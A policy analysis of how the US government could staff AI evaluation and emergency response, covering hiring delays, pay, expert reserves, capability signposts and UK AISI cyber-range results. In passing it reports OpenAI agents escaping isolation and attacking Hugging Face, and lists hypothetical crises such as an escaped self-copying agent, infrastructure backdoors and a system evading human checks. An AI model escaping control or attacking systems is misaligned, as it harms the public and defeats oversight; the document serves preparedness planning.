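Even if Congress gave CAISI the full $84 million, the centre would need a year or more to hire evaluators and get them working. The timetable given earlier allowed 11 months for hiring, clearance and learning the job, but it used the fast end of each range and left out the weeks an agency spends writing a job description and getting permission to advertise.

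### From advertisement to useful work

LawAI estimates that hiring takes three to six months, even under routes that let an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to over a year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, reported that federal hiring overall took an average of 101 days in fiscal 2023, which is close to LawAI's lower figure for hiring and above the target of 80 days.

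| Step | Fast (months) | Slow (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Write and advertise the job (guess) | 1 | 2 |
| Assess applicants and make an offer | 3 | 6 |
| Complete a Top Secret clearance | 6 | 12 |
| Learn the work (guess) | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **12** | **26** |

Some clearances take longer than a year, so the slow column is not the worst case. The 13-month wait for a budget brings the slow total to 39 months. An agency that asked for the post in September 2027 would not have a useful evaluator until December 2030.

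Security clearance is the longest step, but a recruit who starts on CAISI's unclassified evaluations could be useful after six to 14 months and move to classified work later. Starting this way helps less with evaluations for biological weapons, where the most important test questions may be classified.

Clearances also shrink the pool of candidates, because crisis work usually requires ones that only US citizens can get. LawAI cites a White House finding that non-citizens earned 59 per cent of AI-related doctorates from American universities in 2022. Making a post unclassified doesn't fully solve this, since agencies can appoint non-citizens only when they can't find a qualified citizen. Rules on past drug use deter some of the remaining candidates.

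Britain built its institute faster than these figures suggest. The government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the institute that November. The institute published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because the Prime Minister wanted the team in place for an international summit, and few agencies get such attention. Still, the British case shows how much time a government can save when money is available at the start.

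### What agencies advertise for

The federal government has posted more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016, and just under 3 per cent of them explicitly mentioned AI skills, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8 per cent (318 listings) in 2024.

AI job listings then fell along with federal hiring in general. Between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026, agencies posted 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about 11 a month if the count runs to the end of March, down from more than 26 a month in 2024.

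These figures roughly indicate demand, but they are a poor measure of how many experts the government has, because one listing can fill several posts or none. Brookings also found recent listings for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI that mentioned neither AI nor technology, which may have put off people who could do the work. Agencies seemed to be in a hurry to hire AI staff, since a third of the AI listings used a faster hiring route, compared with 17 per cent of other technical listings.

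### Pay or speed

Jennifer Anastasoff runs the Tech Talent Project, which helps bring technologists into government. She disputes that low pay alone keeps experienced people out. MeriTalk reports that at a conference in November 2026 she asked public managers whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. About 11,000 technologists had told her organisation they were interested in public service, but candidates may take other jobs before an agency is ready to hire them.

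Suppose that each month 15 per cent of an agency's remaining candidates accept another job (an invented figure). After two months the agency would still have 72 per cent of the original pool, after six months 38 per cent, and after a year 14 per cent. Those with the best offers would probably leave first, so the remaining candidates would also be weaker on average.

Other programmes have attracted plenty of interest. The U.S. Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. NobleReach, a non-profit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for the 20 places in its first group and 3,000 applicants for its third group.

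But expressing interest takes little effort, and perhaps only a few of those 35,000 people could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Pay matters more for those few. The America First Policy Institute points out that the main federal pay scale stops at $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. The gap is likely to grow. Keller reports in *OPM plans a 3.8% January 2027 raise for federal law enforcement staff* that President Trump's August pay plan would freeze most civilian salaries in 2027. Congress could still change the plan.

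Agencies can supplement salaries on the scale with bonuses of up to 25 per cent, which would bring an evaluator at the top of the scale to $244,000. With OPM's approval they can offer up to 50 per cent, but another rule caps total pay at $250,600. OPM can lift that cap for posts it considers critical.

Anastasoff is probably right about most posts in a testing team, such as software engineers, security staff and procurement specialists. But a senior researcher with shares in an AI company would be offered less than half their pay even if hiring took only two months. An agency should still fix its hiring process first, because higher salaries won't help if candidates have gone elsewhere by the time they get an offer.

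### How UK AISI recruits

UK AISI has built a strong team without matching industry pay. Its 2025 job advertisements offered up to about £145,000, roughly half of it a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. That is close to the top of the main American scale, so the advertised salary can't explain why UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. However, salaries are generally lower in London than in California, so a similar offer is more competitive there.

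The institute also recruited well-known people early, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Researchers may accept lower pay to work with colleagues like these. Access to unreleased models, public computing and a budget for outside research probably help too. CAISI could offer some of this, but it would struggle to promise a stable job while Congress is still deciding its budget.

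There is much less evidence that UK AISI keeps the people it hires. It grew to more than 100 technical staff in about three years, but many different patterns of hiring and leaving could produce that number. It could have hired 33 people a year and lost nobody. It could also have hired 57 a year and lost half of its existing staff each year:

57 + (57 × ½) + (57 × ¼) ≈ 100

The second institute would have far less experience than the first. Anyone who wants to copy the British model should ask what share of each year's recruits are still there two years later.

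American agencies find it harder to keep people since the 2025 cuts. The federal workforce is at its lowest since 1965, according to a Fortune report relayed in UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*. Elizabeth Linos of Harvard told Fortune that large cuts and unstable jobs may deter young people from applying. Probation can last up to three years in some agencies, so even permanent recruits may not feel secure for some time.

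### Routes other than a permanent job

An agency can also borrow experts, hire them for a fixed term or pay another organisation for their work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets it borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres (independent bodies, such as RAND and MITRE, that do much of their work for the government). Expert and consultant appointments are open to people from any employer, including AI companies. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to competitive hiring, includes one for critical short-term needs.

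The table draws mainly on LawAI's comparison, with details of the Tech Force and the 130-day limit from the America First Policy Institute.

| Route | How soon they can start | Cost to the agency | Length of stay | Secret work | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | Three to six months or more | Salary up to $195,200 before bonuses | No limit | After clearance | Full federal rules, which may mean selling AI shares |
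| U.S. Tech Force | Depends on the intake | Full salary | One or two years | After clearance, which uses up part of the term | Many fellows may return to industry |
| IPA loan | Usually three to six months | Negotiable, sometimes nothing | Two years, then up to two more | After clearance | Full rules |
| Expert or consultant | Possibly fast, but the agency must review each role | Up to about $163,000 a year, or nothing if the expert waives pay | No limit if they work only when needed | After clearance | Full rules, even if unpaid |
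| Schedule A, critical need | Weeks or months | Federal salary | 30 days, renewable once | Only if already cleared | Full rules |
| Contractor or research centre | Quickly if a contract exists | Contract price | Length of the contract | Research centres have many cleared staff | Looser than for employees |
| Reserve | Days or weeks, if prepared | Training, then pay when called up | Up to 130 days a year | Cleared in advance | Lighter rules for short service |

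Some tasks need permanent officials whenever AGI arrives. Borrowed staff and consultants can lead projects but can't supervise federal employees, and consultants can't make final policy decisions. So a permanent official should sign any order to shut down rented computers and decide whether a test result justifies a public warning. Permanent officials should also check contractors' work. Brookings found that contractors had helped to develop 72 per cent of the AI systems agencies were already using, counting only systems with information on who built them.

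Building a new set of tests is temporary work, so it suits staff on loan, research centres and fixed-term contracts. Running the tests on every new model is ongoing work and needs a permanent core of staff. Tracing an escaped model may take dozens of specialists for a few weeks and then none for years, which makes it the best case for a reserve.

The mix of recruitment routes depends on when a planner expects very capable AI to arrive. A planner who expects it by 2028 needs people who are already cleared, and would start with research centres, existing contracts and staff loans. A two-year fellow who joins in January 2027 will be gone by January 2029, so fellowships would help with a need that arises in 2034 only if the agency keeps replacing fellows. Permanent staff hired now would have time to become very good at the work by the 2030s. A planner who expects AGI in 2050 would still want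 permanent testers for present dangers, but could keep the other routes small.

Agencies lose a lot of knowledge when experts serve fixed terms. If each recruit spends six months waiting for clearance and learning the work, a two-year fellow is fully useful for only 18 months. A team of 20 such fellows would have about 15 working at full strength at any time, compared with 18 if people stayed five years. One-year fellows who need a slow clearance would be fully useful for an even smaller share of their term, and some would leave just as the clearance came through.

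Short appointments can still achieve a lot when permanent staff know the programme. MeriTalk describes a study of four states that got help with Medicaid renewals from the federal health insurance agency and the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the government. Researchers estimated that the help raised the share of automatic renewals by 21.6 percentage points compared with other states. It may have worked partly because the technologists were paired with people who already understood Medicaid. Fellows at an agency with no AI specialists would have nobody to learn from or to take over their work when they left.

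### LawAI's plan for emergencies

None of the existing routes can reliably bring in dozens of outsiders within days. LawAI's November 2025 report on surge capacity describes seven crises that it thinks could plausibly happen within two to five years and would require this:

- A company's model works out secret details of American spy satellites from public information.
- A military warning system issues false alerts and gets round the rule that two analysts must check each one.
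- A hostile state activates a hidden backdoor in AI that runs essential infrastructure, such as the power grid.
- An American cyber-espionage agent escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and publish it.
- Someone gets round a commercial model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to persuade people to put it in a reservoir.

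LawAI doesn't estimate how likely these crises are. It also chose only crises in which government AI experts could make a substantial difference, so the list can't be used to estimate how often a reserve would be useful. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation in July 2026, which makes at least the fourth crisis more plausible.

The list can help governments decide whom to recruit first, because LawAI names the skills that each crisis would require. It includes model evaluators in all seven crises, safety researchers in six, and specialists in hardware, interacting agents, defence against attacks and data forensics in four each. It includes risk governance in only one and the security of applications built on AI in none. A different set of crises would change these counts, but evaluators seem a safe choice for the first places in a reserve.

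Most of the existing delays come from steps that an agency could take in advance. A university and an agency have to negotiate each IPA loan. A new lender also needs certification, though the certification is permanent and other agencies can use it. For each consultant, officials have to check that the role doesn't duplicate the work of regular staff, and they may have little practice at this. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts in 2021, and its inspector general found no documented process for recruiting them. An agency that usually makes nine appointments a year would struggle to make 50 in a week.

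LawAI makes six recommendations:

- List the AI security experts each agency already has.
- Create a national AI reserve corps, with members who have clearances, train together and have job protection like that of military reservists.
- Put emergency clauses into contracts and keep some experts on retainer.
- Create a hiring route for AI emergencies, or open IPA loans to companies.
- Speed up clearances, for example by using temporary ones and accepting those from other agencies.
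- Employ recruiters who can tell whether an AI expert is any good.

LawAI thinks that only the reserve might come close to solving the problem by itself. It is also the hardest measure to set up, since it needs money, members and an agency to run it. Some other measures are much easier. OPM can create a new Schedule A category without asking Congress, and an agency's existing staff can compile a list of its experts. Both steps would be sensible even without the reserve.

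### The America First proposals

In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute proposed a part-time Tech Force Reserve. Members would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year as special government employees, a legal status with lighter conflict-of-interest rules. They would help agencies adopt AI in normal times, starting at the Pentagon. LawAI's reservists would have the same status but would mostly wait for an emergency.

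The institute suggests $100 million for the Pentagon pilot, to cover pay and clearances. A reservist at the top of the main pay scale costs about $750 a day, or $97,600 for the full 130 days, so the money would pay for about 1,000 of them before clearances and overheads. An emergency reserve is much cheaper to keep ready. Paying a hundred members to train for 20 days a year would cost about $1.5 million, plus the cost of running the exercises and renewing the clearances.

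The institute also wants a hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts". It would let agency heads or their chief AI officers appoint up to 20 people each, outside the normal hiring rules and pay limits. The authority, which copies one the Pentagon already has, would address both low pay and slow hiring, but it would not fund the salaries. Twenty experts at $500,000 each would cost $10 million, CAISI's entire appropriation for 2026.

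Agencies now pay the full salaries of Tech Force fellows, so those with the tightest budgets may take the fewest fellows, even if they need them most. The institute suggests that Congress provide $50 million, or $50,000 for each of 1,000 fellows, so that OPM could pay a third of each fellow's salary.

### What the June 2026 orders required

In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump gave OPM 60 days to expand the Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Three days later, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities for technical AI staff. He also gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government.

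Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum as recognition that bringing in outsiders quickly is a national security need. But OPM could meet the deadline by holding a few meetings, because the memorandum sets no size for the reserve, no date for its first call-up and no budget.

OPM's best-known steps since then concern ordinary recruitment. In late June the Pentagon and OPM started "War Force", a recruitment effort within the Tech Force, according to Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*. In August OPM told agencies to centre their staffing plans on technology recruitment and set a government-wide goal that at least 33 per cent of outside recruits be early in their careers, according to Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*. Later that month it urged agencies to use AI to hire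 faster, according to Robles (2026), in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*.

These measures could help with the standing team. People early in their careers can be excellent AI evaluators because the field is so young, but in an emergency agencies also need people who have handled one before. Using AI to sort applications might save weeks. It would do less to speed up a security clearance that is waiting for an investigator, or to fill a post that Congress hasn't funded.

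The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it, proposed a similar reserve in 2021, called the civilian National Reserve Digital Corps. Members would have worked for the government at least 38 days a year. Members of Congress introduced bills to create such a corps in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law. The most likely reason is that a reserve costs money every year and shows its value only in an emergency, so nobody loses much by postponing it. The 2026 version has the President's support, but it could stall too if no agency gets money and responsibility for it. NSCAI's 38-day minimum is still a good idea, because people who regularly work with an agency's staff should be more useful in a crisis than people who have only signed up.

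### Who would come when called

LawAI acknowledges that in a real emergency, AI companies would want to keep the same people the government was trying to call up. Even a university can end an IPA loan at any time, and might do so when its own systems are under attack. In the earlier worked example, the reserve was the best choice only if it could start work within about six months, and members who never arrived would weaken the case for it more than members who arrived late.

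The reserve's mix of employers matters as much as its size. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 per cent of members from AI companies and 70 per cent of members from universities and non-profits would come in a crisis affecting the whole industry. In a reserve of 60 company employees, 12 would come. If half of the 60 were instead from universities and non-profits, 27 would come. Company employees know the newest systems best, so a planner would still want some in the reserve, but shouldn't count on all of them coming.

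Job protection would help reservists whose employers object, but not those who think, perhaps correctly, that they are more useful at work. If a model escapes from OpenAI, the engineers who built it can probably do more at the company, with access to its records, than in Washington. For such cases, the government may be better off agreeing with companies in advance that their engineers will answer its questions and share evidence, and using reservists from elsewhere to check what they say.

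People from industry may also favour industry. A reservist who expects to return to an AI company in three weeks has a reason to treat it leniently, and may learn a rival's secrets while serving. Looser conflict-of-interest rules make recruitment easier but increase these risks. Barring reservists from cases that involve their employer or its competitors would remove most of the conflict. However, there are so few leading AI companies that some reservists would then have almost nothing to do.

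A bias towards speed is harder to write a rule against, because it needn't involve money. Someone used to releasing products every few weeks may see a month of testing as bureaucracy. America First describes Tech Force fellows as working under managers from the private sector instead of career officials, which could strengthen this bias. But Brookings describes a risk-averse federal culture in which even talented technologists may choose conventional approaches if they doubt their leaders will support experiments. Outsiders may help change that. And some people leave AI companies because they think the companies are moving too fast.

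A sensible division is to have people from industry establish the technical facts, such as how an agent escaped or whether a safeguard works, and have permanent officials decide what to do. Those officials need to know enough to question the findings.

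## When to revise the plan

Any staffing plan an agency adopts in 2026 depends on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and such forecasts have moved by years within a few months. If the plan is fixed, the agency can't correct for a wrong forecast until somebody reopens the budget. Officials can make the plan adaptable by agreeing in advance on signposts, which are developments that would lead them to add or remove positions.

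A signpost should specify a measure, who monitors it, the level that triggers a response, and the staffing action to take at that level. The examples in this table are illustrative, and all the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Level | Owner | Action on staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest hacking task that any model completes with 80 per cent reliability, on a fixed computing budget | 2 hours | CAISI | Advertise ten evaluator posts within 30 days |
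| The same test, for models that anyone can download | 20 hours | CISA | Call up 20 reservists to help repair public systems |
| Unemployment among office workers | 2 percentage points above its five-year average for six months | Labor Department | Move 15 planners to retraining and benefits |

Planners can easily forget that each signpost needs someone to watch it. CISA had no chief AI officer when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so nobody would have been watching a signpost assigned to that role. The action a signpost triggers should refer to positions the agency has already described and costed, or the agency will lose months designing them.

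### What to watch

Sarma and colleagues suggest five areas to monitor. They don't link these to particular posts, so the last column is an inference.

| Area | What to measure | Status in early 2026 | Staff most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of reasoning | Scores on tests that memory alone can't solve | Expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones | Few directly, as it mainly affects the overall forecast |
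| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks largely done by AI | Large gains in programming, with people still setting the direction | Evaluators |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics | Labour planners and procurement officers |
| Spending on computing | Cost of training runs, and whether bigger ones still give better models | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading model | Hardware specialists |
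| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of hacking, biology and autonomous operation | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Security specialists and evaluators |

Each area relates to a dispute among forecasters. For example, if training costs rose tenfold and models barely improved, that would support those who expect current methods to stall.

Status descriptions like these go out of date quickly. The table in the RAND study lists ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, as a benchmark on which models remain well below experts, but elsewhere the study gives the best model's score as about 85 per cent.

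Security hiring should depend on what AI systems have been shown to do, and labour-market hiring on observed economic effects. Governments should therefore not delay hiring a cyber evaluator because productivity figures are weak, or hire benefits planners because an AI system has set a new hacking record. Sarma and colleagues want funding for research and for training new specialists to stay steady even when forecasts change, because research programmes take years to mature and are expensive to restart.

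Demonstrations of new AI capabilities need some interpretation even for security posts, because laboratory tests leave out obstacles that partly determine whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders.

### How early the warning must come

Suppose that an indicator doubles every *d* months and a team takes *T* months to build. The indicator will double T/d times while the agency builds the team, so the signpost has to stand at least that many doublings below the level of concern:

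signpost level = level of concern ÷ 2^(T/d)

If the team takes 24 months and the indicator doubles every four months, the indicator will double six times in that period, so the signpost belongs at 1/64 of the level of concern. If the indicator doubles every three months, it will double eight times, and the signpost belongs at 1/256 of that level.

In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length doubles about 5.1 times in 24 months, so the signpost should be set at about 1/34 of the level of concern.

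The next table assumes that the level of concern is a task that would take a skilled person 80 hours, or two working weeks.

| Doubling time | Signpost for a 24-month lead time | For 12 months | For 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 10 hours | 28 hours | 48 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2 hours 19 minutes | 14 hours | 33 hours |
| 4 months | 1 hour 15 minutes | 10 hours | 28 hours |
| 3 months | 19 minutes | 5 hours | 20 hours |

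One of RAND's example triggers for action is an AI system that completes a software project lasting several weeks on its own. The low end of that range is two weeks, or 80 working hours. If the length of task that models can reliably do doubles every four months, an agency that needs 24 months to build a team before models reach that point should start when they can do tasks of 1 hour 15 minutes. The best model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. An agency that could call up a reserve in six months could wait until models reach 28 hours, which would happen around June 2027 at the same pace.

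Early signposts are politically awkward. Officials have to ask for money because a model can do a task that takes a person about an hour, which doesn't look dangerous.

The doubling time is also easy to get wrong. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate was 8 months. An agency that wanted two years' warning would have used that estimate to put its signpost three doublings early, at one eighth of the level of concern. If the doubling time was actually 4.7 months, the agency would have had only 14 months' warning, and its team would have been ten months late. Even 4.7 months may be too long, since the Institute later found that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

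Shortening the lead time can gain more warning than improving measurement. If a test understates what models can do by half, correcting it gains one doubling, or four months of warning. Cutting the lead time from 24 months to 12 gains a year, as much as correcting an eightfold error. A shorter lead time also reduces the effect of misjudging the doubling time. If the doubling time is three months instead of four, the signpost for a 24-month team should be four times lower, but the signpost for a six-month reserve should fall only from 28 hours to 20.

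The measure needs a fixed computing budget. The AI Security Institute found that letting AI agents use more computing changes their measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. For its 4.7-month estimate, the institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text models read and write. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest test network later in the year, a typical run used 73 million tokens, about 29 times as many. An agency that watched only the test with the lower limit could have badly underestimated what an attacker willing to use more computing could do.

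Slow reviews use up warning time too. Xavier recommends reviewing governance arrangements every three or six months. If officials check an indicator only twice a year, it can pass the signpost almost six months before anyone acts. With a doubling time of four months, that delay is almost one and a half doublings. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s.

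### What happened to the cyber signposts in 2026

RAND's description of models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations alone was soon out of date. In a UK AISI test in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company network. Eight months later, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten "Zero Energy", its hardest simulated network, in every completed run. These details come from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

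| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small, with strong security controls |
| Route to the goal | 32 planned steps, about 20 hours' work for a person | None deliberately planted |
| Results | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
| Defences | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated protection, but no security team |
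| Starting position | Access to the network | Access to the network, and to more internal systems than intended |

In Zero Energy, the models had to obtain an administrator's credential from the research part of a fictional company's network. They received the goal and no hints. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

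Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The testers had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services or real users, and its software updates predated September 2026.

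The institute says the models could do better with a larger budget or a human helper. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the results a significant step up, but warned against treating them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. His reading is fair, but the results still justify hiring more cyber evaluators and defenders, because security hiring should depend on what models have been shown to do, and these models carried out a complex operation alone.

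UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute revised its forecasts of cyber progress upwards throughout the year and models still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. If a specialist body with access to the models underestimated progress this much, an ordinary agency should probably set its signposts lower than its own best guess.

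Zero Energy would have been a poor signpost because it gave no warning between GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, and the later GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every completed run. Tests that award partial credit work better. In The Last Ones, the best earlier model completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, so officials could have seen that models were halfway there. The security company Irregular also grades its tasks by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on Hard tasks rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved an Elite task, which leaves room to measure further progress. The grades are imperfect, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones.

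AISI's expert-level hacking exercises offered an earlier signpost. According to AISI, no model could complete them before April 2025. If the first success had prompted a government to build a team with a 24-month lead time, the team would have been ready in April 2027 at the earliest, a year after a model completed The Last Ones and four months after the Zero Energy results. With a 12-month lead time, it could have been ready for both.

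Defenders may get a little more time before criminals can run such a model without its developer's safeguards. In tests this year, the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as private models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The AI Security Institute cautions that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. But it thinks open-weight models may have comparable cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If a government started building a team in December 2026 and needed two years, the team wouldn't be ready in 2027. The government could still prepare a reserve or move staff it already has.

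### How close AI research is to RAND's trigger

RAND's other example trigger is AI systems substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, but this figure is not directly comparable with RAND's threshold. RAND's measure appears to cover the whole field, while Anthropic's covers one company that is probably ahead of most others, which makes the trigger look closer than it is. However, AI can do most of the work on a project that a person leads, so the share of Anthropic's work that is "substantially automated" may be well above 26 per cent. Anthropic's estimate also relied on ratings from its own models.

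If Anthropic's figure kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 50 per cent in February 2027. Sarma and colleagues offer the trigger as a reason to revise long timelines, and it is reasonable for that, but it would come far too late as a signal to start building a two-year team. A planner could use a lower level, such as 10 per cent, but Anthropic passed that sometime between February and August. Governments would also need other companies to publish comparable figures, which they can't yet count on.

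### Whether triggers should be automatic

An if-then commitment states in advance what action a named person will take if a model passes a stated threshold, so it can be made before anyone knows when it will be needed. Xavier wants public bodies to have triggers of this kind that automatically tighten access, start an independent review or suspend a system. This helps with staffing because officials agree on the response before a crisis, and nobody has to persuade a reluctant minister during one.

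Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as tripwires. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these events. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute what they mean once a model crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments had mostly not promised to act when a model passed those examinations. It shows only that officials ignore thresholds with no commitment attached. The warning about disputes is stronger. If a government had promised to hire 20 people once a model beat Zero Energy, its budget office could now argue that the router error invalidated the test, and the agency could reply that 23 successes in 23 completed runs were enough. Mengesha and colleagues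 note that disagreement over whether someone has crossed a threshold can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

OpenAI's experience gives some support to each side. Its safety framework defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so before the release it expanded its tests of safeguards and security controls. The written threshold seems to have prompted action even though the evidence was uncertain. But OpenAI judged its own model and chose its own response. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

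OpenAI took its most drastic step after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one of these larger runs on 28 August, after setting new security requirements. Governments' signposts should therefore include incidents, such as a second case of an AI agent breaking into a public system, as well as test scores.

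Agencies could collect evidence to settle some of this dispute. The case for automatic triggers would be stronger if agencies using them advertised posts within weeks of a test result while those relying on judgement took many months, and if few of the extra posts turned out to be unnecessary. The case for judgement would be stronger if officials kept waiving or redefining their triggers, or if the most important developments were missing from every list of triggers.

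Researchers could run a less expensive test by taking signposts and forecasts published in 2024, applying them to the next two years, and counting the useful warnings, false alarms and missed events. They would have to use the original wording, because anyone writing signposts for 2025 today already knows what happened.

Until such evidence exists, it makes sense to make only cheap, easily reversed steps automatic. When a model reaches the signpost, the agency could begin clearances, publish job descriptions and hold a decision meeting within 30 days. For larger steps, the plan could let hiring go ahead unless a senior official refuses in writing and gives reasons. An American agency would need money set aside for this.

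### Signposts for a smaller team

Plans also need signposts for scaling down, or each alarm will add positions that nobody removes. One signpost could be that the length of tasks that models can reliably complete fails to double in a year. With a four-month doubling time, it would grow eightfold. Another could be that two successive reviews find evaluators spending less than half their time on evaluations.

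The agency has little reason to use such signposts. Its managers would lose staff and budget, and they would be blamed if a dangerous model appeared the following year. Budget officials and legislators looking for savings have more reason to use them, as do AI companies that dislike scrutiny and other laboratories competing for the same money. Some of these would be tempted to declare a slowdown too soon. It would be reasonable to make the budget office responsible for the signposts, have an outside auditor check the data, and give the agency a right to reply in public.

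Progress can also appear to slow when it hasn't. Scores hardly rise on a saturated test, so decisions to scale down should be based on tests that still have unsolved tasks. Looking only at released models can also hide progress. In 2026, the acceleration was clear only from Anthropic's unreleased models.

The threshold for cutting posts should be lower than the threshold for adding them. In the earlier worked example, the full team was worth its extra cost over the reserve when the yearly chance of a need exceeded 18 per cent. An agency that built the full team at 19 per cent shouldn't dismantle it at 17, because forecasts vary by more than two points and rebuilding would take two years. It might wait until the chance had stayed below 10 per cent for a year (a rule invented for illustration), then leave vacancies unfilled before dismissing anyone.

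### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government is carrying out a review that could change its staffing plans. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, after the leaders of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force. One of its three vice chairs is Scott Kupor, whose Office of Personnel Management sets federal hiring policy.

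The force must report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the count started with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The reported charter also covers whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. These subjects don't include how many experts the government needs.

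On 12 October, Kupor said the Super Intelligence Force was considering how the government could independently verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance. Those officials would need to understand the audits, but the report of the interview does not include a number of posts. Kupor discussed staffing more directly in November, in his personnel role, when he suggested that the U.S. Tech Force might add tracks for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). The Tech Force recruits for government technology in general, and he did not present the idea as a finding of the Super Intelligence Force.

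Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the force for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress. This is a practical problem for staffing because the force can recommend posts but only Congress can fund them. Without new money, the force could still name signposts and make someone responsible for each one.

The timing is poor for anything that needs money. Agencies' requests for fiscal 2028 were normally due in September 2026, before the force existed, so the White House would have to add new posts to the President's budget at the last moment. Otherwise the money would come in October 2028 at the earliest, 20 months after the report. At UK AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, models would by then reliably complete hacking tasks about 19 times as long as they could at the time of the report.
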